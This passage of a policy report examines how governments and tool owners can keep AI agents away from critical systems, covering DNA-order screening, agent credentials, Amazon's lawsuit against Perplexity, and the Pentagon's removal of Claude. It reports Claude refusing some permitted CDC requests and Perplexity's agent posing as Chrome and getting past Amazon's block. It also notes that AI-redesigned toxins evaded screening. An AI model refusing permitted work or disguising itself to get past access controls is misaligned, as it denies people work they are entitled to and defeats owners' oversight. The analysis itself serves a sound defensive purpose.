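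Most of these machines are too weak to be critical tools, and a robot arm that can barely lift a cup doesn't need a licence. Cheap drones are more worrying, because both sides in the war in Ukraine have turned them into weapons. A government that wants to stop people from arming drones within its borders has a better chance of controlling the explosives, which already require permits in many countries, than the drone or the AI model.

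### Which machines are well protected?

In the United States, the protection depends heavily on who has to agree before somebody connects a model:

| System | Who has to agree first? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices that companies sell | Usually the FDA | Waivers, and changes to the model after clearance |
| Nuclear plants | The nuclear regulator, if the change raises the risk enough | The plant first judges whether it needs to ask |
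| Large power plants and transmission lines | The operator | The government can audit the decision but not refuse a careful one |
| Local power lines and water | Usually nobody outside the utility | Small utilities have few specialists |
| Ordinary cars | The carmaker, within the ban on Chinese and Russian software | Software that owners install later |
| Home-made drones and robots | Only the person who builds them | Nobody else may know about the connection |

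These rules aren't always strictest where the danger is greatest. UpDoc had to get federal clearance for an app that advises one patient at a time, while a water company would need only its own manager's consent to let an AI agent control a whole city's pumps.

A government could narrow that gap by requiring a permit before any software takes automatic control of important water equipment. Inspecting 50,000 water systems one by one would take years, so it would make sense to approve each supplier's product once, as the FDA does, and let any town install it under the same conditions. A utility that built its own controller would have to apply separately. Many small towns would probably choose an approved product to avoid the paperwork.

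## Can the owners of critical tools keep AI systems out?

A town that buys an approved pump controller still has to stop strangers from operating it. It issues credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, to its own staff and programs. The controller rejects any command without a valid credential, whether it comes from a person or an AI agent.

Tool owners have an advantage over model hosts and developers because they can refuse access to anyone, without knowing which model that person uses or where they got it. A host can refuse only its own customers, and a developer that has published its weights can't refuse anyone. Because a tool owner's refusal doesn't depend on anyone else's cooperation, it is one of the few controls that can work against criminals.

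A credential shows only that a tool's owner once gave somebody permission to use it. It doesn't show whether that person is typing or has handed the login to an AI agent. DNA suppliers, online shops and banks have dealt with this problem in different ways.

### How a supplier screens a DNA order

Biologists can send a DNA synthesis company a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T and receive the DNA some days later. Most of this DNA goes into ordinary research, but someone could also order genes from a dangerous virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its account of the problem in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private groups had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

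A supplier that screens orders uses software to compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. An expert reviews any match with a "sequence of concern", since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The supplier also checks the customer's identity and, for a worrying sequence, asks for evidence of a legitimate use. It can then fill the order, refuse it or report it. The US health department's guidance, in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern and keeping records of each transfer.

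Screening DNA orders doesn't stop anyone from connecting an AI model to a supplier. An agent with a university's account can order a harmless gene, and the supplier has no reason to object. The supplier refuses dangerous orders whoever places them, so it doesn't have to work out whether an AI designed the sequence or filled in the form.

Checking DNA sequences works because a sequence contains much of the evidence that it is dangerous. A water company can't check pump commands as easily because a command doesn't contain much of that evidence.

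### Which screening rules are binding?

US rules on DNA screening have long consisted of advice and conditions on research grants. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

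To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a genetic sequence) using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.

Under the policy, an institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a good reason to watch what their researchers' AI agents order.

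But the duties come in stages, won't apply fully until October 2027, and don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with some federally funded customers may screen everyone, while one that sells only to private customers can save money by not screening. According to NTI, major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law for the whole market, which makes sense because they now have to compete with firms that skip the checks. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that researchers, security experts and former White House officials called in June for compulsory screening. Both houses of Congress have bills on it, and NTI wants them merged into a law that covers every supplier.

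Europe has moved in the same direction. British government guidance from October 2024 asks suppliers to screen orders and customers but doesn't require it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make checks compulsory for companies selling in the EU, but it won't be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules may spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a small supplier that sells only in its own country has no such incentive.

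### How well does screening work?

The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to screen orders. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The share of suppliers that screen is probably lower, because the largest companies are members.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. It wants more than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Even if the industry reached both goals, a determined buyer would need to find only one careless supplier. Monrad and colleagues therefore want public information to leave such a buyer unsure which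 suppliers might let an order through.

DNA suppliers have done badly in at least one realistic test. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, MIT researchers sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the DNA. The test covered only one virus and is three years old, but it shows why the new American policy has NIST test suppliers instead of taking their word.

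AI makes screening harder because it can design proteins that may work like a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence. In a study published in 2025, a team led by Microsoft used AI tools to redesign 72 worrying proteins on a computer, and existing screening software missed many of the new versions. The team told the software's makers before publishing, and after updates the programs caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers didn't make any of these proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been dangerous.

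Google DeepMind has developed a prototype, SynthID Bio, that watermarks AI-generated proteins without making them work less well, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. This could help suppliers recognise designs from cooperative developers, but somebody who designs a protein with an open-weight model at home doesn't have to add a watermark.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that experts cautiously welcomed the November policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said it was uncertain whether NIST would get the money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that the policy would make misuse harder, but that some of its key wording was vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that synthesis is only one of several routes to a dangerous pathogen.

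Benchtop machines may become the biggest difficulty, because they let a laboratory make its own DNA without a supplier seeing the order. The policy requires these machines to refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But as Gronvall notes, the requirement applies only to new machines, and the government merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones.

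### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is the best test so far of a website's right to refuse AI agents. Amazon objects when another company's agent buys things on its site for a customer. Although an online shop is hardly a critical tool, the anti-hacking law Amazon relied on also protects a web page where an engineer sets pump speeds.

Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter that Comet had passed itself off as Google's Chrome browser, and that Perplexity had refused to make its agent identify itself. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

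Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). Both laws apply only if someone has accessed a computer without permission.

On 9 March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon while the case continued. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit appeals court put it on hold about a week later, and the same court threw it out on 4 August.

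The decision depended on how Comet works. According to Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool, and that Perplexity was not accessing it.

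The court kept its ruling narrow, writing that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Ropes & Gray think an agent that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers might get a different result. *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules* (Miller, 2026) suggests the ruling may push developers towards agents that work through the user's browser instead. Those agents are also the hardest for a website to recognise.

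Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are in the best position to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September.

The ruling still lets Amazon set rules for its users through its terms of service, and breaking them can be expensive. In an earlier case, LinkedIn largely failed to use the anti-hacking law to stop a company called hiQ from collecting public profiles. But a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, and *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law.

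Contract law could also make users responsible. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks what the decision means for Perplexity's customers if they are the ones accessing Amazon. Amazon is unlikely to sue thousands of shoppers, but a water company could discipline an engineer who gave an agent access to its control system.

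Website owners can also block agents without going to court. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors, by name, to stay away. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) reports that Muse gave no name, so Amazon relied on its conditions of use. Amazon's website still recognised Muse's users and showed them a warning. This suggests that a company with Amazon's resources can detect at least some agents that don't identify themselves, though a small utility would find that much harder.

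### When an agent looks like its user

Suppose an engineer at the water company can adjust the pumps from home through a website. One night the engineer logs in, asks an AI agent in the browser to manage the hill tank, and goes to bed. The website receives the right password from the engineer's usual computer, followed by ordinary clicks, so the company's records show that the engineer worked all night.

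The company could look for signs of automation, such as clicks at unusually regular intervals. But agents are getting better at using websites, and a stricter test would also block more human users. Someone who controls a computer by voice because of a disability might look more like a program than an agent does. The growth of general-purpose browser tools, which AISI measured, will make this problem more common.

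A more reliable method is to require a step that software on the engineer's computer can't complete alone, such as touching a physical security key before each change of pump speed. The agent could prepare a change while the engineer slept, but it couldn't carry it out. However, a tired engineer might still approve every request without reading it. For the most dangerous commands, the company could require someone to flip a switch in the control room, or set up the plant to accept no commands from outside.

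### How card networks deal with agents

Banks and card networks want AI agents to buy things, as long as they can recognise the agents and limit their spending. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, an approved agent receives a token, which is a substitute number tied to that agent, instead of the customer's card number. The customer can limit what the agent may buy, and the bank can cancel the token without replacing the card.

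Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, helps shops recognise agents. An approved agent adds a digital signature to its requests, and the shop checks the signature before letting the agent continue. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a mandate, which is a signed record of the customer's instructions. For example, a customer might allow an agent to buy two concert tickets for no more than €150, and the mandate would help settle a later dispute.

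Spending limits are especially useful because they don't depend on the model behaving correctly. If the payment system limits a token to €150, an agent can't use that token to spend more, even if its model malfunctions or a dishonest website tricks it.

But customers don't have to use any of these schemes. Someone can give an ordinary card number to an agent on their own computer, which fills in the checkout page. This may look like any other purchase to the bank, though the bank can still decline the payment if the amount or the shop seems unusual.

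European payment law, under rules that predate concerns about AI agents, requires banks to get two separate proofs of identity from the customer for many online payments, such as a fingerprint and a registered phone. Each confirmation is valid only for a particular amount and payee. Small payments are often exempt, and a customer could let an agent read the codes on the phone, but an agent with only a stolen card number would usually fail.

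Cryptocurrency, which many of the payment tools in AISI's count use, offers much less protection. Anyone with the private key to a wallet can send money from it without a bank's approval. Governments can regulate the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and the issuers of some digital dollars can freeze them, but these controls usually take effect after the agent has made the payment.

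### Could agents carry identifiers?

Card networks recognise only the agents that take part in their schemes. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and co-authors propose a broader scheme that would give each running copy of an AI system an identifier. They compare it to aircraft identifiers, which pick out a particular Boeing 747 and also let people look up information about other 747s.

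An agent's identifier could link to its safety certificates, its history of accidents, and the person to call if it needs to be shut down. For example, the water company could refuse any agent without a certificate for industrial equipment. Anyone could make up an identifier, so it would need a digital signature from an organisation the company trusts. The signature would prove that the organisation vouches for the agent, but it wouldn't guarantee that the agent will run the pumps well.

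*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South, Chan and others, proposes credentials that show who authorised an agent and what it may do. The credentials build on standards that websites already use for logins. With such a credential, a bank could confirm that a water company's finance director had let an agent pay suppliers up to €10,000 each. If the agent then tried to send €50,000 to an unknown account, the bank could refuse.

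A host can automatically attach identifiers to the agents it runs, but a person who runs Qwen3.8-27B at home controls all the software and can leave the identifier out. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses this problem and suggests that cloud companies and tool owners could make access conditional on measures such as identifiers. A self-hosted agent would then need an identifier to use the tool.

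Requiring identifiers works when the tool serves only programs. A bank can require a signed credential for every request to its API because no person uses the API by hand. A website also has to let people in, so an agent without an identifier can pose as a person. To prevent that, the website would have to make people prove they are human.

### Objections on privacy and competition

Many people would dislike having to show a credential before visiting a website. If the same identifier were used everywhere, companies could track a person from a bank's website to a pharmacy's. Cryptography can reduce this risk by letting people prove one fact, such as that they have a permit, without giving their name. But whoever issues the credentials would still have the power to shut people out of many services. Giving issuers that power seems acceptable for pump controls but excessive for news sites.

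The rules could also interfere with useful automation. Journalists and researchers often use programs to study large websites, which the websites may not welcome. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute and two civil liberties groups warned that Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking laws would discourage such work.

DNA customers have a different privacy concern, because a sequence can be a valuable trade secret. SecureDNA, a free screening system that Esvelt helped to develop, helps protect such secrets by encrypting a sequence before comparing it with the database.

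The competition objection is harder to answer. Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to protect its own shopping assistants, Rufus and Buy For Me, and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The appeals court also worried that a ban would reduce consumer choice. Amazon replies that other apps that buy for customers, such as food delivery services, have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

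Amazon may have good reasons to refuse an agent that stores passwords, as it accuses Meta's Muse of doing (Meta says Muse can't see them). But Amazon would also profit from refusing a safe agent. If a government gave owners a stronger right to refuse agents, it could require them to apply the same safety test to their own agents as to rivals' agents. Card networks would need a similar rule, because a start-up that failed to get Visa's or Mastercard's approval could lose much of its business.

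### When can governments require these checks?

A government can most easily require checks when a tool has few suppliers and customers can't get it elsewhere. For example, two card networks handle a large share of card payments in many countries, and every bank already needs a licence, so a regulator that wanted spending limits for AI agents could easily identify the companies that would have to enforce them.

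Physical delivery also makes it easier to screen customers, because a DNA supplier needs an address for the parcel and usually has days to examine the order. Most customers will accept a check that costs a few euros if they are spending hundreds. A website that returns an answer in half a second can't investigate each visitor, and one that sells cheap goods may lose customers if it tries.

Checks achieve much less when many suppliers offer the same thing. If one online shop refuses to sell an AI agent a kettle, the agent can buy one from another shop. A government could require every shop to check, but it would have to enforce the rule against millions of websites, many of them abroad. For free software there may be no supplier to regulate, because anyone can pass on a copy.

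DNA synthesis companies are still among the owners better able to keep AI systems out, though benchtop machines could weaken their control. If thousands of laboratories make their own DNA, a government will have to rely on the screening software inside each machine. It would therefore make sense to regulate the machines' manufacturers while there are few of them and most laboratories still order DNA by post.

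Water pumps have many owners, but a criminal group that wants to cut off a particular city's water has to get into that city's pumps, so poor security at a utility elsewhere doesn't help it. A government can require each utility to use strong logins, limit the speeds its pumps accept, and have a person confirm dangerous commands. These measures would work against an outsider's AI agent whatever model it used, but they wouldn't stop the utility from giving its own agent a login.

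## Can a model be removed once an institution depends on it?

A water company can cancel its AI agent's login in a minute. But after five years of using it, the company may have let go its night staff and the last people who knew how to run the pumps by hand. If a government then orders the company to remove the model, the company may say that it can't, or at least not yet.

The largest test so far is the US military's removal of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026. The order allowed 180 days, and the work took about seven months, judging by officials' statements. So an institution can remove a model it depends on, but the military replaced Claude with other companies' models and never tried to work without AI. It also answers to a single chain of command, unlike water companies.

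### The dispute over two uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By then the department was also using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners.

Anthropic let the military use Claude for purposes it forbids to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations. It kept two main limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, but these existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them technically, read the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model already on the military's systems. Claude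 Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. Although Anthropic had never published Claude's weights, it had little more control over these copies than the developer of an open-weight model has over copies of that model.

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, thought the limits endangered operations. In his account, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He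 was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

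The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to do so. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a supply chain risk. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) called this step unprecedented in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. The department's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The appeals court in Washington dates that order to 6 March, while the California court dates it to 5 March.

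A developer's usage policy is a weak control when a government customer can switch to a rival. Anthropic's refusal did not settle whether the military could connect AI to autonomous weapons, because the military could buy a different model. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in a memo to staff.

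### How the removal went

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude and then, on 2 March, told staff to find out which of their work depended on it. For a critical system, that check should come first. Many of these agencies probably used Claude as an office assistant, so blocking a website or an account was enough. The California court suspended Trump's order on 26 March, so the civilian ban was in force for only a month.

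The military had built Claude into more of its work. At the end of February, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available only on its unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). xAI had agreed to supply its Grok model for classified systems, but Axios' sources doubted that Grok could match Claude. On 17 March, the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

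A Reuters story that Air Force Times carried two days later reported that some staff were delaying the removal of Claude because they were still using it to build workflows, or series of automated tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle. Others obeyed because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

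In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

The 180 days, counted from 6 March, ran out on 2 September. Eight days later, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Maven is a platform from the software company Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets. According to a statement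 in October, the military's use of Claude had ended.

The BBC's sources contradicted Michael about Maven, saying Claude was still in the system in late September. Both accounts could be partly right, for example if new models had taken over most of Maven's work while a few older functions still relied on Claude. Michael had an interest in making the transition look quick, and the anonymous sources may have known only one part of a large system. Outsiders can't check either account because the systems are classified.

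While most of the military was removing Anthropic's older models, the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, started using the company's new Mythos model in April, according to news reports that the California court cites.

Even so, the military finished, or nearly finished, in about half the time Saunders predicted. He may have been too pessimistic, or the department may have rushed the certification. The difference matters because a rushed security review of targeting software could be more dangerous than using Claude for a few more months.

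### Why it took months

In principle, an engineer can replace a hosted model by changing its name in a program. This works best for simple programs, such as the one that controls the water company's pumps. Maven was much more complicated. Its developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of its prompts and workflows, and one of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, so engineers have to retest them.

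The users have to adjust too. Scientific American points out that every model fails in its own ways. An analyst who has learned which of Claude's summaries to distrust will not know at first where Grok goes wrong.

Certification added more time, because a new model has to pass security reviews before it can connect to a classified system. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. These reviews are meant to keep unsafe software out of critical systems, but if an unsafe model is already in use, they also delay its replacement.

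The Pentagon had also let itself depend on one supplier in its classified systems. Michael said this would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since any developer can fall behind its rivals.

Finally, staff had reasons to think that the order might not last, and people who expect a ban to end soon have little incentive to rebuild their workflows. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal finding, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. As late as September, a top Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

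### Why the Pentagon could do it at all

Hegseth could give orders to everyone who ran the systems. The department also knew who its contractors were, and told them to report how much they relied on Anthropic and start winding down that reliance. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel told Janes on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, simply because the department had issued guidance.

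Capable rivals to Claude were also available. Michael said in September that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, though this opinion was convenient for him. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but this was largely because the military's general AI platform didn't yet let staff build agents.

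The Pentagon could also keep running its copies of Claude while it prepared replacements, because Anthropic did not control them. By contrast, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 in June, customers lost the model in one evening. Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to continue its services to the Pentagon for up to six months, and Amodei had already offered to help with the move.

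But this was a change of supplier, and a government that wanted to disconnect AI altogether could not hand the work to rival models. There is only a little evidence from the Pentagon about how that would go. One official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in programs like Microsoft Excel. The official considered this wasteful, but the work continued. A water company could also go back to manual work if it still had staff who knew, for example, how fast to run each pump when a tank was half empty.

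### What the courts allowed

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The California court considered the older one, which Congress passed to protect military systems from adversaries who might sabotage them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, and that the law did not let Hegseth forbid defence contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

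The appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's decision under a broader 2018 law on 25 September, by two to one (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as it should, and the majority held that good intentions are no defence. Anthropic had no hidden switch, but it trains each new version of Claude, and the military can't keep using old versions forever.

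Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The California record contains no evidence that Anthropic could shut down a deployed model. But a model can refuse a request because of its training or safeguards, which may be just as bad for the person waiting for an answer. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and the record contains no evidence of malice.

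Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces limits in its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying the Pentagon and being declared a threat. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, takes the opposing view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, its reaction to Lin's decision. It argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

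The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor, which would probably have been slow, expensive and uncertain. Any government that wants to stop only certain connections faces the same difficulty. It may find it easier to remove a model completely than to remove it only from the dangerous tools, even though complete removal also ends many harmless uses.

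Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling threatened all defence contractors (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

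A victory for Anthropic would not bring Claude back to the Pentagon. Lin's order of 26 March had paused the bans but expressly left the department free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government almost certainly has the right to choose what its own staff use. The lawsuits are about how it may treat a supplier it rejects, and how far it can control that supplier's other customers.

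### Bans before anyone depends on the model

Keeping a model out is much easier than removing it. On 28 February, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. Its staff had no workflows to rebuild because they had never had the model.

Governments acted almost as early against the Chinese company DeepSeek. Within weeks of the release of its R1 model in January 2025, Texas, Taiwan and Australia had banned its products from government devices, and several South Korean ministries had blocked access. Few offices could have come to rely on DeepSeek by then.

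There is little public evidence on how well staff complied, and some of it is discouraging. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon employees used DeepSeek's chatbot for at least two days before the department began to block it. Thousands of defence staff could also use a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage, an approved American platform that didn't connect to Chinese servers. This arrangement was sensible if officials were worried about data going to China, but blocking the chatbot did not resolve any concerns about what the model itself might do.

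China has put limits on an agent rather than a particular model. OpenClaw is a free program that connects a model of the user's choice to email, files and other software on the user's computer. It spread quickly in China in early 2026. In March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had warned staff not to install it on office devices. Some told employees who already had it to inform their superiors, so that the device could be checked and the program possibly removed. Some notices required approval for OpenClaw but did not ban it. Meanwhile, some local governments were offering support to companies that built on it.

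A government worried about what AI models are connected to would need something closer to the Chinese approach. A rule against OpenClaw restricts access whichever model staff choose, whereas a rule against Claude lets them give another model the same access. But OpenClaw is one of many such programs, and an engineer can write a simple version in an afternoon. No published figures show how many state employees removed it. The instruction to report existing copies suggests that the authorities didn't know how many there were.

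### What it cost to remove Huawei

The United States has tried to remove technology that private companies depended on. In 2020, Congress set up a programme to help smaller telephone and internet companies replace equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, which it considered a security risk. Many rural companies had bought this equipment because it was cheap. The largest American carriers had mostly avoided it, partly because of earlier government pressure, so they had much less to remove.

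Congress first provided $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, then found that the approved companies needed about $4.98 billion, so it could pay only about 40 percent of each company's costs. In 2024, the FCC's chairwoman warned that many companies could not finish the job without more money and that some rural customers might lose service. Congress let the FCC borrow another $3.08 billion that December, more than four years after creating the programme. Meanwhile, much of the equipment that Congress considered too dangerous to keep remained in use.

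Replacing a model should usually cost less than replacing the radios in a telephone network. A telephone company has to send crews up its towers, but a water company can install a new model from an office. Testing the new model is the expensive part, as at the Pentagon, and the cost depends on how much the company has built around the old one. A small utility with one pump controller might need a week for testing, while a bank with thousands of agents might need months to find them all before it could start.

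More importantly, the programme shows that a government that orders companies to remove something they bought legally has to decide who pays, and that small companies may be unable to comply until it does. If the water company couldn't afford a new controller, a fine would leave it with less money to buy one.

### What this means for private companies

A government controls private companies less directly than its own army, but it can put pressure on the companies it buys from. After Trump and Hegseth announced the bans in February, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with questions and worries. One of its partners switched to a rival model for a contract with the FDA. Trade associations told the California court that contractors were losing contracts, having to redesign products, and getting no clear guidance on work that Claude had already helped produce.

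Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* advised them to check software from other companies as well as their own, since a supplier might have built Claude into a product without making it obvious. A water company that buys its pump software would have the same difficulty.

A government cannot use contracts to pressure a company that sells it nothing. To make such a company disconnect a model, it needs a law, a licence condition or a safety order, which the company can challenge in court. Judges may defer less to the government than they did in Anthropic's case. When the appeals court refused in April to pause the designation, it weighed one company's financial losses against the military's need for AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department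 of War*. A water company could argue, perhaps correctly, that disconnecting a model immediately would endanger the public.

A regulator therefore has good reason to act while companies can still manage without the model. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules makes this harder because it gives utilities until December 2027 to build AI into their operations and then exempts many of the systems they have by then. A regulator could instead let a utility connect a model only if the utility keeps a list of what the model controls, tests a second model in advance, and has enough trained staff to run the pumps by hand.

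The last condition would be the least popular, because many utilities want the model so that they don't have to pay those staff. But a utility would need them if the government decided that no AI should control the pumps, because it couldn't switch to a second model. The regulator could check that the staff can still do the work by having the company switch the model off for one night every few months, with the engineers on site in case the tank runs low.

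## How long does a restriction last before equally capable models are available elsewhere?

If a government makes a water company give up one AI model, an equally good one may be on the market a few months later. In 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones on most measures. Restricting a leading model therefore leaves about half a year before people can download one that matches it on tests, and perhaps longer before they can download one that is as reliable at long, complicated jobs.

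Restricting a new model does not delay the use of AI to run the pump, because people can already download models that can set a pump speed every half hour. The delay from a restriction matters for abilities that only the newest models have. In 2026, the ability that worried governments most was hacking, which could give a stranger control of the pump.

### Who catches up first

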